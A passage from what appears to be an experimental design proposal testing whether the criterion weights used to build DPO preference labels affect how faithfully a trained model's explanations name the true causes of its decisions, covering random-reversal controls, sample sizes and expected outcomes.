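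Everything else stays the same, including the starting model, the DPO settings and the number of pairs. Any pair that ties in one version has to be dropped from all of them. The random reversals show whether an effect comes from which labels the new weights change or only from how many they change.

Most labels will be the same in every version. In the earlier calculation, moving from equal weights to 0.4 for faithfulness changed only 5% to 15% of labels. A dataset with few real trade-offs could therefore show no effect, even if the weights matter for the pairs with trade-offs. The researchers should include many cases where the true reason is hard to explain simply. They should also train two more models, one on the Equal labels and one on the Moderate labels, using only the pairs where those labels are opposite.

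The main outcome should be whether explanations of new cases name the causes found by altering the inputs. People's predictions about altered applications would be a good second outcome, followed by another judge's scores on each criterion, with and without an adjustment for length. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% in the share of explanations that name the main cause would take about 1,100 cases per version, or fewer if every version explains the same cases. Each version would also need at least three training runs, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

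If equal weights are the problem, faithfulness should be lowest in the Equal version and rise as the weight on faithfulness increases, and the random reversals should not produce the same rise. If all the versions are equally faithful, the cause of unfaithful explanations is more likely to be the judge's scores, the candidate explanations or DPO itself, and changing the weights won't fix it.
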